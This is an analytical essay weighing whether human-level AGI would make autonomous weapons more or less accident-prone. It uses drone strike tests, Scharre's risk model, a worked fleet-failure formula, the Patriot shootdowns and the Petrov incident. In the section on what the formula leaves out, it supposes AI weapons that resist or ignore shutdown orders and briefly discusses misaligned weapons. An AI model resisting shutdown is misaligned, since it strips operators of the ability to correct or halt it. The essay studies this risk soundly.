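# Would human-level artificial general intelligence reduce or increase the accident risks of autonomous weapons?

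## Autonomous weapons, human-level AI and what counts as an accident

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Its software applies criteria that people wrote or patterns it has learned from examples, and either can fail in situations the designers did not foresee. The weapon may then hit civilians or friendly troops, or fire on another country's forces during a crisis. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A weapon with that ability might recognise an unforeseen situation and hold its fire, but it might also fail in ways that simpler software cannot.

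The clearest early statement of this problem is a footnote in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. In the main text, Scharre writes that autonomous systems, unlike people, cannot step outside their instructions and use common sense. He adds in the footnote that future general intelligence could in theory consider the broader context and adapt to novel situations, but that such systems, if anyone could build them, would bring "other potentially more serious challenges". For those challenges he cites *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that far exceed human ability and may pursue goals their makers did not intend.

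Scharre did not say whether the added dangers would outweigh the gain in a weapon. Bostrom was writing about superhuman AI, so it is unclear how much of the warning applies to human-level AI. In the body of the report, Scharre described a milder form of the same trade-off, in which more sophisticated software copes with a wider range of conditions but is harder for its operators to predict.

### Who decides to attack

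Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* notes that there is no generally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The usual distinctions depend on what a person does between switching the weapon on and the moment it strikes.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved. Scharre's example is the American HARM missile, which homes in on an enemy radar's signal after a crew fires it at that radar. Under the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the operator must have picked out an individual target or a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and can't just name a model of tank and leave the weapon to find one.

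A supervised autonomous weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Armed forces use these weapons to defend bases and crewed ships against many incoming missiles at once, when nobody could approve each shot in time. The value of the supervision depends on speed. Scharre compared it to a steering wheel in a self-driving car, which may help an attentive driver at low speed but gives an inattentive driver in dense highway traffic only the illusion of control.

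A fully autonomous weapon attacks without anyone being able to intervene. For example, the Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over a wide area, searches for radars and dives on one that its operators did not choose. The US Department of Defense calls both supervised and fully autonomous weapons "autonomous" because both can select and attack targets without further input. This wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report.

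These categories describe who makes the decision, which Scharre treated as independent of how capable the machine is. A household thermostat is a very simple device, but it runs fully autonomously while its owner is away. Conversely, a highly intelligent system could do nothing more than recommend targets to an officer who approves each one.

### What "human-level" leaves open

Most military software today is narrow, meaning engineers built or trained it for one task, such as recognising vehicles in images. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, handle many kinds of task and provide the closest existing evidence about AGI.

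The common description of AGI as "human-level AI" is imprecise. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) asked which humans the phrase refers to and which of their capabilities the machine has to match. He also noted that AI already exceeds people at some things. His own definition combines independence of action, breadth of scope and competence at cognitive tasks, each at or above the level of the most capable people.

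The accident risk of a weapon controlled by human-level AI depends a good deal on which humans the AI is compared with. An AI that matched the average adult would be equivalent to an untrained recruit, whom no army lets choose targets alone, while one that matched the best people at everything would have the skills of an experienced targeting officer, a military lawyer and someone who grew up in the district under attack. Averages across tasks can also mislead, because an AI that writes excellent battle plans but misreads gestures in a poor thermal image would still shoot the wrong person. Any claim about how AGI would affect accident risk should therefore include the abilities the AGI is assumed to have.

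The ability that matters most in this debate is coping with the unexpected. Brittleness is the tendency of a system to work well in expected conditions and fail abruptly outside them. Scharre gave the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down as the aircraft crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The testers knew about the date line but had missed how it would interact with the software. The example also shows that complex machines may behave predictably and safely nearly all the time, contrary to the common belief that they are erratic, but nobody can say with confidence where the safe conditions end.

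### Accidents and misuse

The accidents considered here are unintended engagements, a term the Department of Defense applies to any use of force against people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend" American forces to attack. It also covers harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 version of the policy, which Scharre quoted, covered only force "resulting in damage". The current version drops that condition, so a shot at the wrong vehicle counts even if it misses.

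An engagement counts as an accident if it was unintended, whether or not the weapon malfunctioned. A weapon that works exactly as designed can still produce an unintended engagement if the people who launched it misjudged what it would do in that place. A malfunction does not always produce one, since a missile may break down and fall into an empty sea.

Misuse does not count as an accident. If a commander orders a weapon to attack a village and it does, the commander intended the result, even if the order was criminal. But an accident can result from enemy interference, and the Department of Defense lists jamming, decoys, false signals and cyber-attacks among the causes of failure, along with software errors and unanticipated situations. If an enemy tricks a drone into striking a hospital, the strike is an accident for the drone's operators because they did not intend it. Researchers call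 a weapon misaligned if its goals differ from those of its operators. An attack caused by that difference is also an accident, since it is an unintended engagement even if nothing in the machine has broken.

Strikes that a human approves by mistake are harder to classify. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a school, believing it is a barracks, and a semi-autonomous weapon destroys it. On a literal reading of the American definition, the officer intended that building to be the target. But the officer did not intend the harm, and if an autonomous weapon had mistaken the same school for a barracks, the strike would certainly count as an accident. A fair comparison has to count both, because otherwise weapons under human approval look safer than they are when their errors are merely classified differently.

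A low accident count also does not by itself show that a weapon is safe to use, since a weapon that never fires would never hit the wrong target. The Department of Defense accordingly states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". It asks for an acceptable level of risk from a weapon that still does its job.

### Two strike tests

In January 2026 the Swedish start-up Scaleout and the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors tested a strike drone in Sweden. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest among the targets it had found, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds. People had set the mission's parameters and pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by as a failsafe. *This NATO-backed drone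 AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone also relied on a map drawn by a person. By the Pentagon's definitions, it was probably a supervised autonomous weapon in this test, though it did not need a radio link to complete the attack.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes the modest software used in a winter strike demonstration at Karlskoga, apparently the same trial, although Tom's Hardware lists it separately. A small vision model, YOLOv8 Nano, ran on a computer board that hobbyists can buy. It examined about 30 camera frames a second, drew a box around each object it detected, and attached a type and a confidence level. The system then estimated each object's distance by comparing its size in the image with the known size of that type of vehicle. It averaged repeated sightings to fix positions to within one or two metres.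 A weighted formula scored each detection against criteria set for the mission, and the drone pursued whatever scored highest. If the drone lost sight of the target, it flew to the target's last known position and searched again.

Nothing in that chain represents why a vehicle is there or what the people around it are doing. Scaleout acknowledges that camouflage or unfamiliar target types will degrade the vision model. Its remedy is to retrain the model on field data and send the drones an update, which helps later missions but not the one in which the problem first appears.

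Scout AI, an American start-up, has tested a different kind of weapon. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a closed trial in central California. After the company's software received a command, an AI model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) planned the mission. It delegated parts of the mission to models of around 10 billion parameters on an off-road vehicle and on the drones the vehicle carried. These smaller models sent commands to the steering and flight controls. The vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, one of which destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge. Nobody intervened during the mission. Scout AI had started with the same type of general model that underlies civilian chatbots and retrained it for planning and perception.

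The company's system is much closer to general intelligence than Scaleout's drone, but it may have had less freedom to choose its target. *An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots* gives an example of the commands Scout AI uses in its demonstrations: "destroy the blue truck 500 meters east of the airfield". If the order in California was similar, a person had already chosen the target. The models still had to find the right truck and work out how to reach it, but the weapon would be semi-autonomous, or close to it, under the Pentagon's definition. Scaleout's drone used a small vision model and a scoring formula to pick its own target.

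A weapon therefore needs no general intelligence to be autonomous. Evidence from the war in Ukraine supports this. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted Russian V2U drones found computers able to run perception and decision software, but no components through which an operator could control the drones. Based on that evidence and the drones' behaviour, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon, and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Transformer wrote in March 2026 that no weapon had yet reached full autonomy, because people still take part somewhere in the chain of events that ends in a strike. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since someone has to launch even a V2U. *Ukraine's Future Vision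 and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, also from CSIS, found that Ukrainian firms prefer small models that they train on small datasets.

Neither test is evidence about accidents, because each was a demonstration by a company with a commercial interest in the result, and success against one vehicle on a range doesn't establish a failure rate. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official whom Jacobs cites, thinks the United States needs such experiments to stay competitive, but he stresses how hard it is to verify that large models behave reliably.

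### Three comparisons

Since narrow autonomous weapons already exist, one way to frame the question is to compare an AGI weapon with a narrow one that has the same armament and the same freedom to attack, so that only the machine's intelligence differs. This comparison is the most favourable to AGI, because brittleness is the narrow weapon's main weakness. It is also the relevant comparison for an army that has already decided to do without human approval of attacks, for instance because jamming cuts its radio links.

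It is harder for an AGI weapon to be safer than a weapon whose attacks a person approves. Scharre's report compares autonomous weapons with this alternative throughout. The person supplies the common sense that the software lacks, and can stop a failing weapon before it attacks again, which limits its damage potential (the harm it can do before someone corrects it or it stops). An AGI weapon would have to replace both the person's common sense and the person's ability to stop the weapon. It could easily be safer than the Swedish drone but more dangerous than the same drone with an officer approving each target.

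AGI can also be compared with human soldiers, who have general intelligence and still kill civilians and their own comrades by mistake. In this comparison, AGI has to do better than tired and frightened people, which may be easier than outperforming an officer at a screen with time to think. Scharre notes that soldiers also commit atrocities. A machine that never did so would have a moral advantage that accident counts would not include.

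## How to compare the accident risk of two weapons

Comparing an AGI weapon with a narrow one, or with a weapon whose attacks a person approves, requires a measure that applies to all three. Scharre defines risk as the probability that a weapon fails, together with the consequences if it does. US Department of Defense policy likewise aims to minimise "the probability and consequences" of failures.

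General intelligence most directly affects the probability of an accident, because it might make a weapon less brittle. Its effect on the consequences of an accident is less obvious. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than a human-controlled one, but he considers it riskier in one respect, because a whole fleet could fail at once.

### Damage potential

In Scharre's model, a weapon's damage potential depends on five factors. One is inherent hazard, or how much harm the weapon can do if it performs its task wrongly. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs has a higher inherent hazard than one with a taser, and a weapon that hunts people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only tanks or radars. The other factors are the time between failure and correction, the speed of attack, the amount of ammunition and the geographic reach.

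Accident risk depends on both how long a supervisor takes to react and how often the weapon fires. If a supervisor needs a minute to notice a problem and react, a weapon that fires every ten seconds can make about six wrongful attacks in that minute, while a weapon that fires once an hour will probably make one at most.

Replacing a drone's narrow software with AGI would not change its warhead, ammunition or range. The time it takes to correct a mistake could become shorter or longer. An AGI weapon might detect its own mistake and stop before any person saw it, but its operators might also take longer to realise something was wrong, because its behaviour would be more varied and harder to interpret.

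Identical weapons run identical software, so a flaw in one is probably present in all of them. Scharre therefore argues that armed forces must add up the damage potential of every weapon of a type in operation at one time. One person's mistake can also kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

### Four anti-radar weapons

Scharre illustrates the model with four weapons that attack enemy radars. The HARM missile and the Harpy loitering munition are real, and the other two are hypothetical drones, one semi-autonomous and one fully autonomous. All four could use the same sensor and targeting algorithm. He then supposes that the algorithm begins to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

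The danger from the HARM is fairly limited. The missile flies for about four and a half minutes and has a narrow field of view, so it can hit a wrong object only if that object is in view during the short time the seeker is active. The crew choose each target, so they can consider beforehand whether it is in a city. After one bad shot, they can stop firing.

The Harpy stays in the air for more than two and a half hours and searches a wide area, which makes it more likely to encounter something it will misidentify. Each Harpy can destroy only one wrong target, because it destroys itself in the attack. However, the operators may be unable to recall Harpies already in flight. If they launched twenty before learning of a fault, those Harpies could destroy twenty wrong targets.

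The semi-autonomous drone also searches a wide area, but it sends data on each radar it finds, possibly with an image, to a person who approves or refuses the strike. If the person approves, the drone fires a missile similar to the HARM. A faulty algorithm would send this person bad suggestions. One missile might still go astray, but the person could then correct for the fault or halt the attacks.

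The fully autonomous drone needs no approval and carries several missiles. Depending on its design, it might stay aloft for 8 to 24 hours and roam over thousands of miles. It could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

The algorithm has the same error rate in all four cases, so testing the algorithm alone cannot establish how dangerous the weapon is. The better judgement of a general intelligence would make little difference in a HARM, which operates for a few minutes and has one likely target, but the accident risk of the fully autonomous drone would depend almost entirely on judgement.

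Whether a weapon can return also affects how armed forces use it. Launching a Harpy is a decision to use force, because nobody can get it back. A reusable drone can patrol before fighting begins, and if it is fully autonomous, it may start hostilities without a human deciding to.

### A formula for a whole fleet

Scharre points out that the number of accidents depends on the risk in each instance multiplied by the number of exposures. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, put the Patriot air-defence system's potential interactions with friendly forces in the millions. With that many exposures, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces each time could produce hundreds of such attacks in a major campaign.

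This multiplication covers errors that occur separately. Adding shared faults gives a simple formula, which is a simplification of Scharre's model and does not appear in his work:

expected wrongful attacks per day = N×p + q×N×m

Here N is the number of weapons, p is the daily chance that a given weapon makes an isolated error, q is the daily chance that a shared fault affects the whole fleet, and m is the number of shots each weapon carries. The average number of isolated errors per day is N×p, and each causes one wrongful attack. Fleet-wide failures add an average of q×N×m wrongful attacks per day, on the pessimistic assumption that every weapon fires all its shots at wrong targets.

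In this invented example, a fleet has 1,000 narrow weapons with four shots each. Every weapon has a 1% chance per day of an isolated error that causes one wrongful attack, so the fleet averages ten such attacks a day. The fleet also has a 0.01% chance per day of a fleet-wide failure that would cause 4,000 wrongful attacks. This adds 0.4 to the daily average, for a total of 10.4.

If an AGI fleet of the same size and armament made isolated errors a tenth as often, p would be 0.1% and the fleet would average one such error a day. If fleet-wide failures were no more likely than in the narrow fleet, the total would average 1.4 a day. The AGI fleet would do better on average unless its daily chance of a fleet-wide failure exceeded about 0.235%, more than twenty times the narrow fleet's.

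| | Narrow fleet | AGI fleet at the break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated errors per day | 10 | 1 |
| Daily chance of a fleet-wide failure | 0.01% | 0.235% |
| Expected wrongful attacks per day | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Chance of at least one fleet-wide failure in a year | 3.6% | 58% |
| Expected wrongful attacks per day if a supervisor halts a fleet-wide failure after 50 | 10.0 | 1.1 |

At the break-even point, the two fleets make the same average number of wrongful attacks, but fleet-wide failures account for about 90% of the AGI fleet's attacks and 4% of the narrow fleet's. The narrow fleet makes about ten wrongful attacks every day and has a fleet-wide failure about once in 27 years. The AGI fleet makes about one a day, but about every fourteen months a fleet-wide failure causes 4,000 in a single day. An army would presumably ground its weapons after such a day, so it would not use them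 long enough for the averages to even out.

A weapon can therefore make fewer errors and still be more likely to cause a catastrophe. The example doesn't show that this would be true of AGI, because the values of p and q are assumptions and would be difficult to measure for a real weapon.

The break-even point depends strongly on ammunition. The AGI fleet does better on average as long as its q exceeds the narrow fleet's q by less than the difference between their values of p, divided by m. If each weapon had a single shot, like the Harpy, the AGI fleet could have a daily chance of fleet-wide failure of up to 0.91% before it lost its advantage. With twenty shots each, the limit would fall to 0.055%. The number of weapons doesn't affect the break-even point, but it still determines how large a fleet-wide failure would be.

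A supervisor who can stop a fleet-wide failure changes the result even more. If the supervisor can halt it after 50 wrongful attacks, the expected total at the earlier break-even point falls to about 1.1 for the AGI fleet but only to about 10.0 for the narrow fleet. The AGI fleet would then be the worse choice on average only if it suffered a fleet-wide failure on more than about 18% of days. Stopping these failures helps the AGI fleet much more because they cause most of its expected harm. But 50 attacks is a demanding limit. If the fleet needed an hour to fire all its ammunition at a steady rate, the supervisor would have 45 seconds to intervene. The calculation doesn't show whether people can act that quickly in practice.

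### What the formula leaves out

The calculation with a supervisor assumes that the weapons obey the order to stop. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists this as an assumption that may fail, because an AI system might resist being shut down. If the AGI fleet ignored the order in half of its fleet-wide failures, its total would rise from 1.1 to about 5.8 wrongful attacks a day. If the fault that caused the wrongful attacks always made the weapons ignore the order too, the total would return to 10.4 and the stop mechanism would be useless.

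A weapon that ignores commands can do harm without attacking anyone. Scharre credits John Borrie, of the UN's disarmament research institute, with comparing such a weapon to a "mad guard dog" that no longer answers to its owner. Friendly troops would have to keep away from the area, but the number of wrongful attacks in the formula would be zero.

The formula also gives every wrongful attack the same weight, so a shot at an empty truck counts as much as one at a full hospital. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, expressed risk in terms of outcomes such as civilian casualties and deaths among friendly forces. AGI might do better on that measure than on a count of errors, if its understanding helped it avoid the worst mistakes.

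Escalation is harder to include because the political consequences are not proportional to the number of attacks. A single strike on another country's warship during a crisis could start a war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites AI policy researcher Chris Meserole, who has said that de-escalation would be exceedingly difficult if another country interpreted a military AI accident as aggression. According to the paper, this is partly because the responsible government may be unable to explain convincingly what happened or guarantee that it won't happen again.

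It is unclear which fleet is more likely to cause escalation. If one wrong shot is enough to start a war, the narrow fleet, with its ten errors a day, has ten times as many ordinary chances to start one. But a government might persuade a rival that one strike was a mistake, and would find this much harder after hundreds of its weapons had attacked together.

Averages can also hide where the harm falls. Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Inherent Risk*, draw on research into self-driving cars to warn that a system with a good overall balance may still behave unacceptably under specific conditions. For example, an AGI fleet might make one error a day where the narrow fleet made ten, yet make nearly all of them in villages where people carry farm tools that resemble rifles. There would be fewer errors in total, but the villagers might be in more danger than before.

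Finally, the formula leaves out the harm that an enemy does if the weapon is absent or fails to fire. Braun and colleagues treat this as a separate risk from the harm that the weapon itself causes, whether intended or unintended. In their example, debris from a missile intercepted by an air-defence battery may injure people on the ground, but without the battery the missile would reach its target. This risk is very hard to calculate because it depends on guesses about what the enemy will do.

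### How much risk is tolerable

A complete comparison would show which weapon is safer, but both might still be too dangerous to use. Existing military standards largely leave it to officials to judge whether a weapon is safe enough. Under the American standard for system safety, as Braun and colleagues describe it, engineers reduce the risk, and the authority buying the system then has to accept the remaining risk. The British standard centres on the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

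The accident risk a society tolerates also changes with circumstances. Braun and colleagues suspect that people would barely tolerate an accidental missile launch in peacetime but might judge it differently under threat of attack. Since weapons can take decades to develop, designers may have to choose a level of safety without knowing which situation will apply.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has decided what failure rates are acceptable for high-risk AI, whereas aviation has a standard of one in a billion. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies have set their own, weaker standards instead. They want military AI to meet thresholds like those for other safety-critical systems.

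Their example is the safety integrity levels, a scale for how often a system may fail when called on to act. The strictest level allows between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000, while the least strict allows up to one in ten. Scharre's imaginary weapon, with its 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces, would be at the edge of the strictest level if each encounter counted as a demand. A useful limit would therefore have to account for how many encounters the weapon will have, as well as its failure rate.

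Khlaaf and Myers West also distinguish individual risk, the annual chance that a given person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people. They discuss the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and a design target a thousand times lower. Under a similar limit on individual risk from weapons, the two fleets at the break-even point would rate roughly equally, provided their wrongful attacks were equally deadly and fell on the same population. But the narrow fleet could meet a limit on societal risk that the AGI fleet exceeds, because the AGI fleet is about sixteen times as likely to have a fleet-wide failure within a year.

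Khlaaf and Myers West argue that comparing AI with average human performance is not an acceptable substitute for such limits, because AI systems fail in ways that are distinct from human failures and hard to predict. The formula supports part of this objection. An AGI weapon might make fewer isolated errors than a soldier but belong to a fleet that could fail all at once, which soldiers do not do. The human comparison is still relevant, because an army that rejects a weapon may send soldiers instead, and it needs to know how many people those soldiers would kill by mistake.

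Others have proposed ranking risks by category. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) includes a proposal for a five-tier hierarchy. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, offers a more detailed method. It uses a grid that plots the severity of harm, from minimal to major, against likelihood, from 0 to 1 in bands of 0.2. Each square is rated as negligible, low, high or extreme risk.

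One weakness of the grid is that its probability bands don't specify a time period. If a fleet-wide failure counts as major harm, the invented narrow fleet, with a 3.6% chance of failure per year, rates as low risk, and the invented AGI fleet, with a 58% chance, rates as high risk. Per day, both chances are far below 20%, so both fleets rate as low risk. Regulators would have to agree on a period before using the grid.

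Blanchard and colleagues would adjust a likelihood for the strength of the evidence behind it, so that an unlikely event with weak evidence could rank alongside a likelier one with strong evidence. Raising each yearly estimate by one band to account for weak evidence would make the narrow fleet high risk and the AGI fleet extreme risk. This adjustment matters especially for AGI weapons, because there is no record of how they behave.

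The next step is to weigh the rating against what the international community values. Blanchard and colleagues suggest comparing how much a weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, with how important its military benefit is. They express this as a ratio, and a higher ratio means less tolerance for the weapon. They decline to assign numbers because states have not agreed on acceptable risks and any figures might seem arbitrary.

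International negotiations have not produced a threshold either. In November 2026, states party to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not settle whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability is a matter of degree, so such a ban would need a dividing line. Red lines for AI in general have the same problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes them as largely qualitative and too vague to enforce consistently.

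The Pentagon is giving more weight to the risk of delay. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that its policy on autonomous weapons must now be reviewed every year to keep pace with AI. In September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a separate memorandum on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and it requires interim approval when tests point to "low or manageable risk".

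This approach is reasonable when the main danger is frequent, isolated errors, which tests can reveal quickly. It is less suited to rare failures of a whole fleet. In a 30-day trial, the AGI fleet at the break-even point would have a 93% chance of no fleet-wide failure, and the officials approving it would see about one wrongful attack a day, compared with ten a day for the narrow fleet.

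## Accidents that judgement and understanding might prevent

An AGI weapon might make fewer isolated errors than a narrow one because it could recognise when something fits none of the categories it knows. A narrow weapon picks the category that fits best, even when none is right, and attacks if that category's score passes a threshold.

A high confidence score doesn't guarantee a good match. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment with image-recognition software that generally identified objects as well as people can. It labelled some pictures as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence, though they looked to people like static or wavy lines.

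A person can notice that something is wrong, look for more information, work out what the commander wanted and hold fire. Scharre quotes another writer's account of an American air crew that did most of this within seconds over Serbia on 17 April 1999. Headquarters had given the crew the coordinates of a mobile radar. They launched a weapon that one officer steered using an infrared camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

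The crew understood that their commander wanted to destroy a radar, not whatever was at those coordinates. A narrow weapon could also have turned away if its designers had given it a category for churches, but they would have had to anticipate churches and everything else that might stand where a radar was supposed to be. The strongest form of the argument for AGI is that general knowledge would protect against mistakes nobody had foreseen. A machine could also apply that knowledge faster than a person and without getting tired.

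This protection depends on the weapon having time to process information, other sources to check it against, and permission not to attack. A missile seconds from impact, with one camera and no radio link, could do little with general intelligence except turn away.

Holding fire also has a cost, because the target may be real. If the aim is to minimise expected harm, a weapon should attack only when

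h × E > (1 − h) × W

Whether a weapon should attack depends on the probability that the target is hostile, the harm the enemy will do if the weapon holds fire, and the harm of a wrongful attack. If a wrongful attack would be nine times as bad as letting an enemy go, the weapon should attack only when it is more than 90% sure. A narrow weapon with a fixed threshold in effect has a fixed ratio between the two harms, which its designers chose before they knew the circumstances. A general intelligence could estimate the probability and both harms in each case, though it could also get them wrong.

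### Rifles, rakes and ambiguous orders

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Scharre distinguished between recognising an object and judging a person. A drone might see someone in a dark alley holding either a rifle or a rake. Developers could collect images of both from many angles and in different light, and AI would probably become better than people at telling them apart.

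Identifying an object as a rifle does not show whether the person holding it is an enemy. Civilians in the area may carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits, and a person with a shovel may be a combatant whom the drone has just watched burying a bomb. More pictures of rifles would not help much, because the same picture could show a fighter in one place and a shopkeeper in another. Scharre accepts that reasoning systems might combine all this information, but he would be very cautious about using them to do so.

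Orders can require the same kind of judgement. Scharre gives the example of telling troops in a crisis that they may use force to defend themselves but must not start a war. Soldiers may not know exactly what that means, but their commander trusts them to work it out from the situation. A programmer would have to turn the order into rules, such as how close an unknown ship may come, and any fixed distance will be wrong in some encounters. Scharre thinks AI might come to understand the consequences of its actions as a person does, but he would not count on it.

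Commanders also leave much unsaid. In a 2018 Carnegie Council talk, *Army of None*, Scharre recalled being with an army sniper team on a mountain in Afghanistan. A girl of about five or six walked around the team's position with some goats, reporting on the soldiers by radio, and Taliban fighters arrived soon after. Scharre believes the law of war would have allowed the soldiers to shoot her because she was scouting for the enemy, but none of them suggested it. He thinks a machine programmed only to comply with the law would have killed her.

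Under the Pentagon's definition, her death would probably have been an unintended engagement, since it is hard to imagine that the commander meant to target her. An AGI would very likely know, even without being told, that soldiers do not want to shoot small children. Whether it would act on that knowledge depends on its goals.

### The Patriot shootdowns

American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. Both crew members died.

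The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the accident to several failures. The Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for this classification were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and investigators thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The battery queried the Tornado's transponder, which did not respond, most likely because it had lost power, a fault that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification system that all coalition aircraft used.

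The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

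The Tornado matched the programmed criteria, so the software had no mismatch to detect, and the case doesn't fit the usual account of brittleness. An AGI would have had to doubt a good match. It might have reasoned that coalition aircraft were flying home through this airspace and that transponders sometimes fail, and then asked the neighbouring battery. The crew could have reasoned the same way, but they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

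The second aircraft was a US Navy F-18, whose pilot was killed on 2 April. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the accident to a misunderstood order. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades and helped the US Army study the shootdowns. After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units had put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile where the track had been and probably locked onto the F-18 because it was nearby.

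An AGI controlling the launcher might have prevented the accident by asking the officer whether to fire. A simple confirmation prompt, or a control panel with separate commands for preparing and firing, could also have prevented it.

People already knew about some of the weaknesses behind both accidents. Scharre quotes the Defense Science Board, which was puzzled that nobody had fixed the identification system after it performed poorly in many training exercises. Hawley had warned about automated air defence in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. These accidents are therefore weak evidence that armies need a machine able to handle the unforeseen.

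The aftermath is better evidence that AGI would help. The Army added oversight of firing decisions and trained crews on similar incidents, but according to Hawley, such incidents still occur in tests of new Patriot software, especially when operators face unscripted events they haven't seen before. He also argues that rote drills make people brittle in the same sense as the algorithms. AGI would therefore help less if an army trained it, as the Patriot crews had been trained, to follow drills and fire quickly.

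### The F-22s at the date line

Eight F-22s nearly crashed after their computers failed at the international date line. In his 2018 talk, Scharre said the aircraft lost most of their digital systems, and the pilots got home only because they could stay close to a tanker flying with them that did not have the same computers.

AGI is supposed to make improvisation like following the tanker possible, but an AGI running on the F-22's own computers might have shut down along with the other systems. The pilots could improvise because their thinking did not depend on the faulty software. To do the same, an AGI would need separate hardware and some way to control the aircraft after the main systems had failed.

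A simulated crossing in testing would probably have revealed the fault before the accident. An AGI might have been more useful on the test team, where it could have suggested this test.

### What Petrov knew

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow on 26 September 1983 when a warning system reported five American nuclear missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Doctrine required him to report the attack to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He told them instead that the system was malfunctioning. He was right. The system's satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

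In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre described what Petrov knew that was not part of the warning itself:

- The satellite system was new, and Petrov knew that a lot of technology like it did not work.
- An American first strike with only five missiles made no sense, because the Soviet Union would still be able to retaliate.
- Ground radars, which should have seen missiles coming over the horizon, had detected nothing.
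- If he was wrong, a great many people would die.

Designers could have turned some of this into rules. For example, a system could wait until the radars had detected something before confirming an attack, though this would shorten the warning by several minutes. A rule to ignore small attacks would be riskier, because an enemy who learned of it could exploit it.

Petrov's distrust of the new system was a judgement about base rates. Suppose, for illustration, that the satellites produce one false alarm a year and a real attack happens once a century. Without further evidence, an alarm is then a hundred times more likely to be false than real. The satellite's reading, however clear, does not account for these odds.

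Petrov later said he had thought the chance of a real attack was about 50/50. At those odds, whether the formula favours holding fire depends only on which mistake would be worse. A false report could have helped start a nuclear war. Failing to report a real attack would have taken away some of the few minutes Soviet leaders had to respond, but radar might soon have given them a second warning. Petrov's understanding of the stakes may therefore have mattered as much as his knowledge of missiles.

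The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that present-day language models already have much of this background knowledge and could learn to be cautious, and asked whether they might have judged as well as Petrov. Scharre replied, "They might, maybe," but said the question was how reliably. Nobody has data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like, so developers cannot train a model on real examples. Nor can they measure its accuracy in real conditions, the way they can with a self-driving car.

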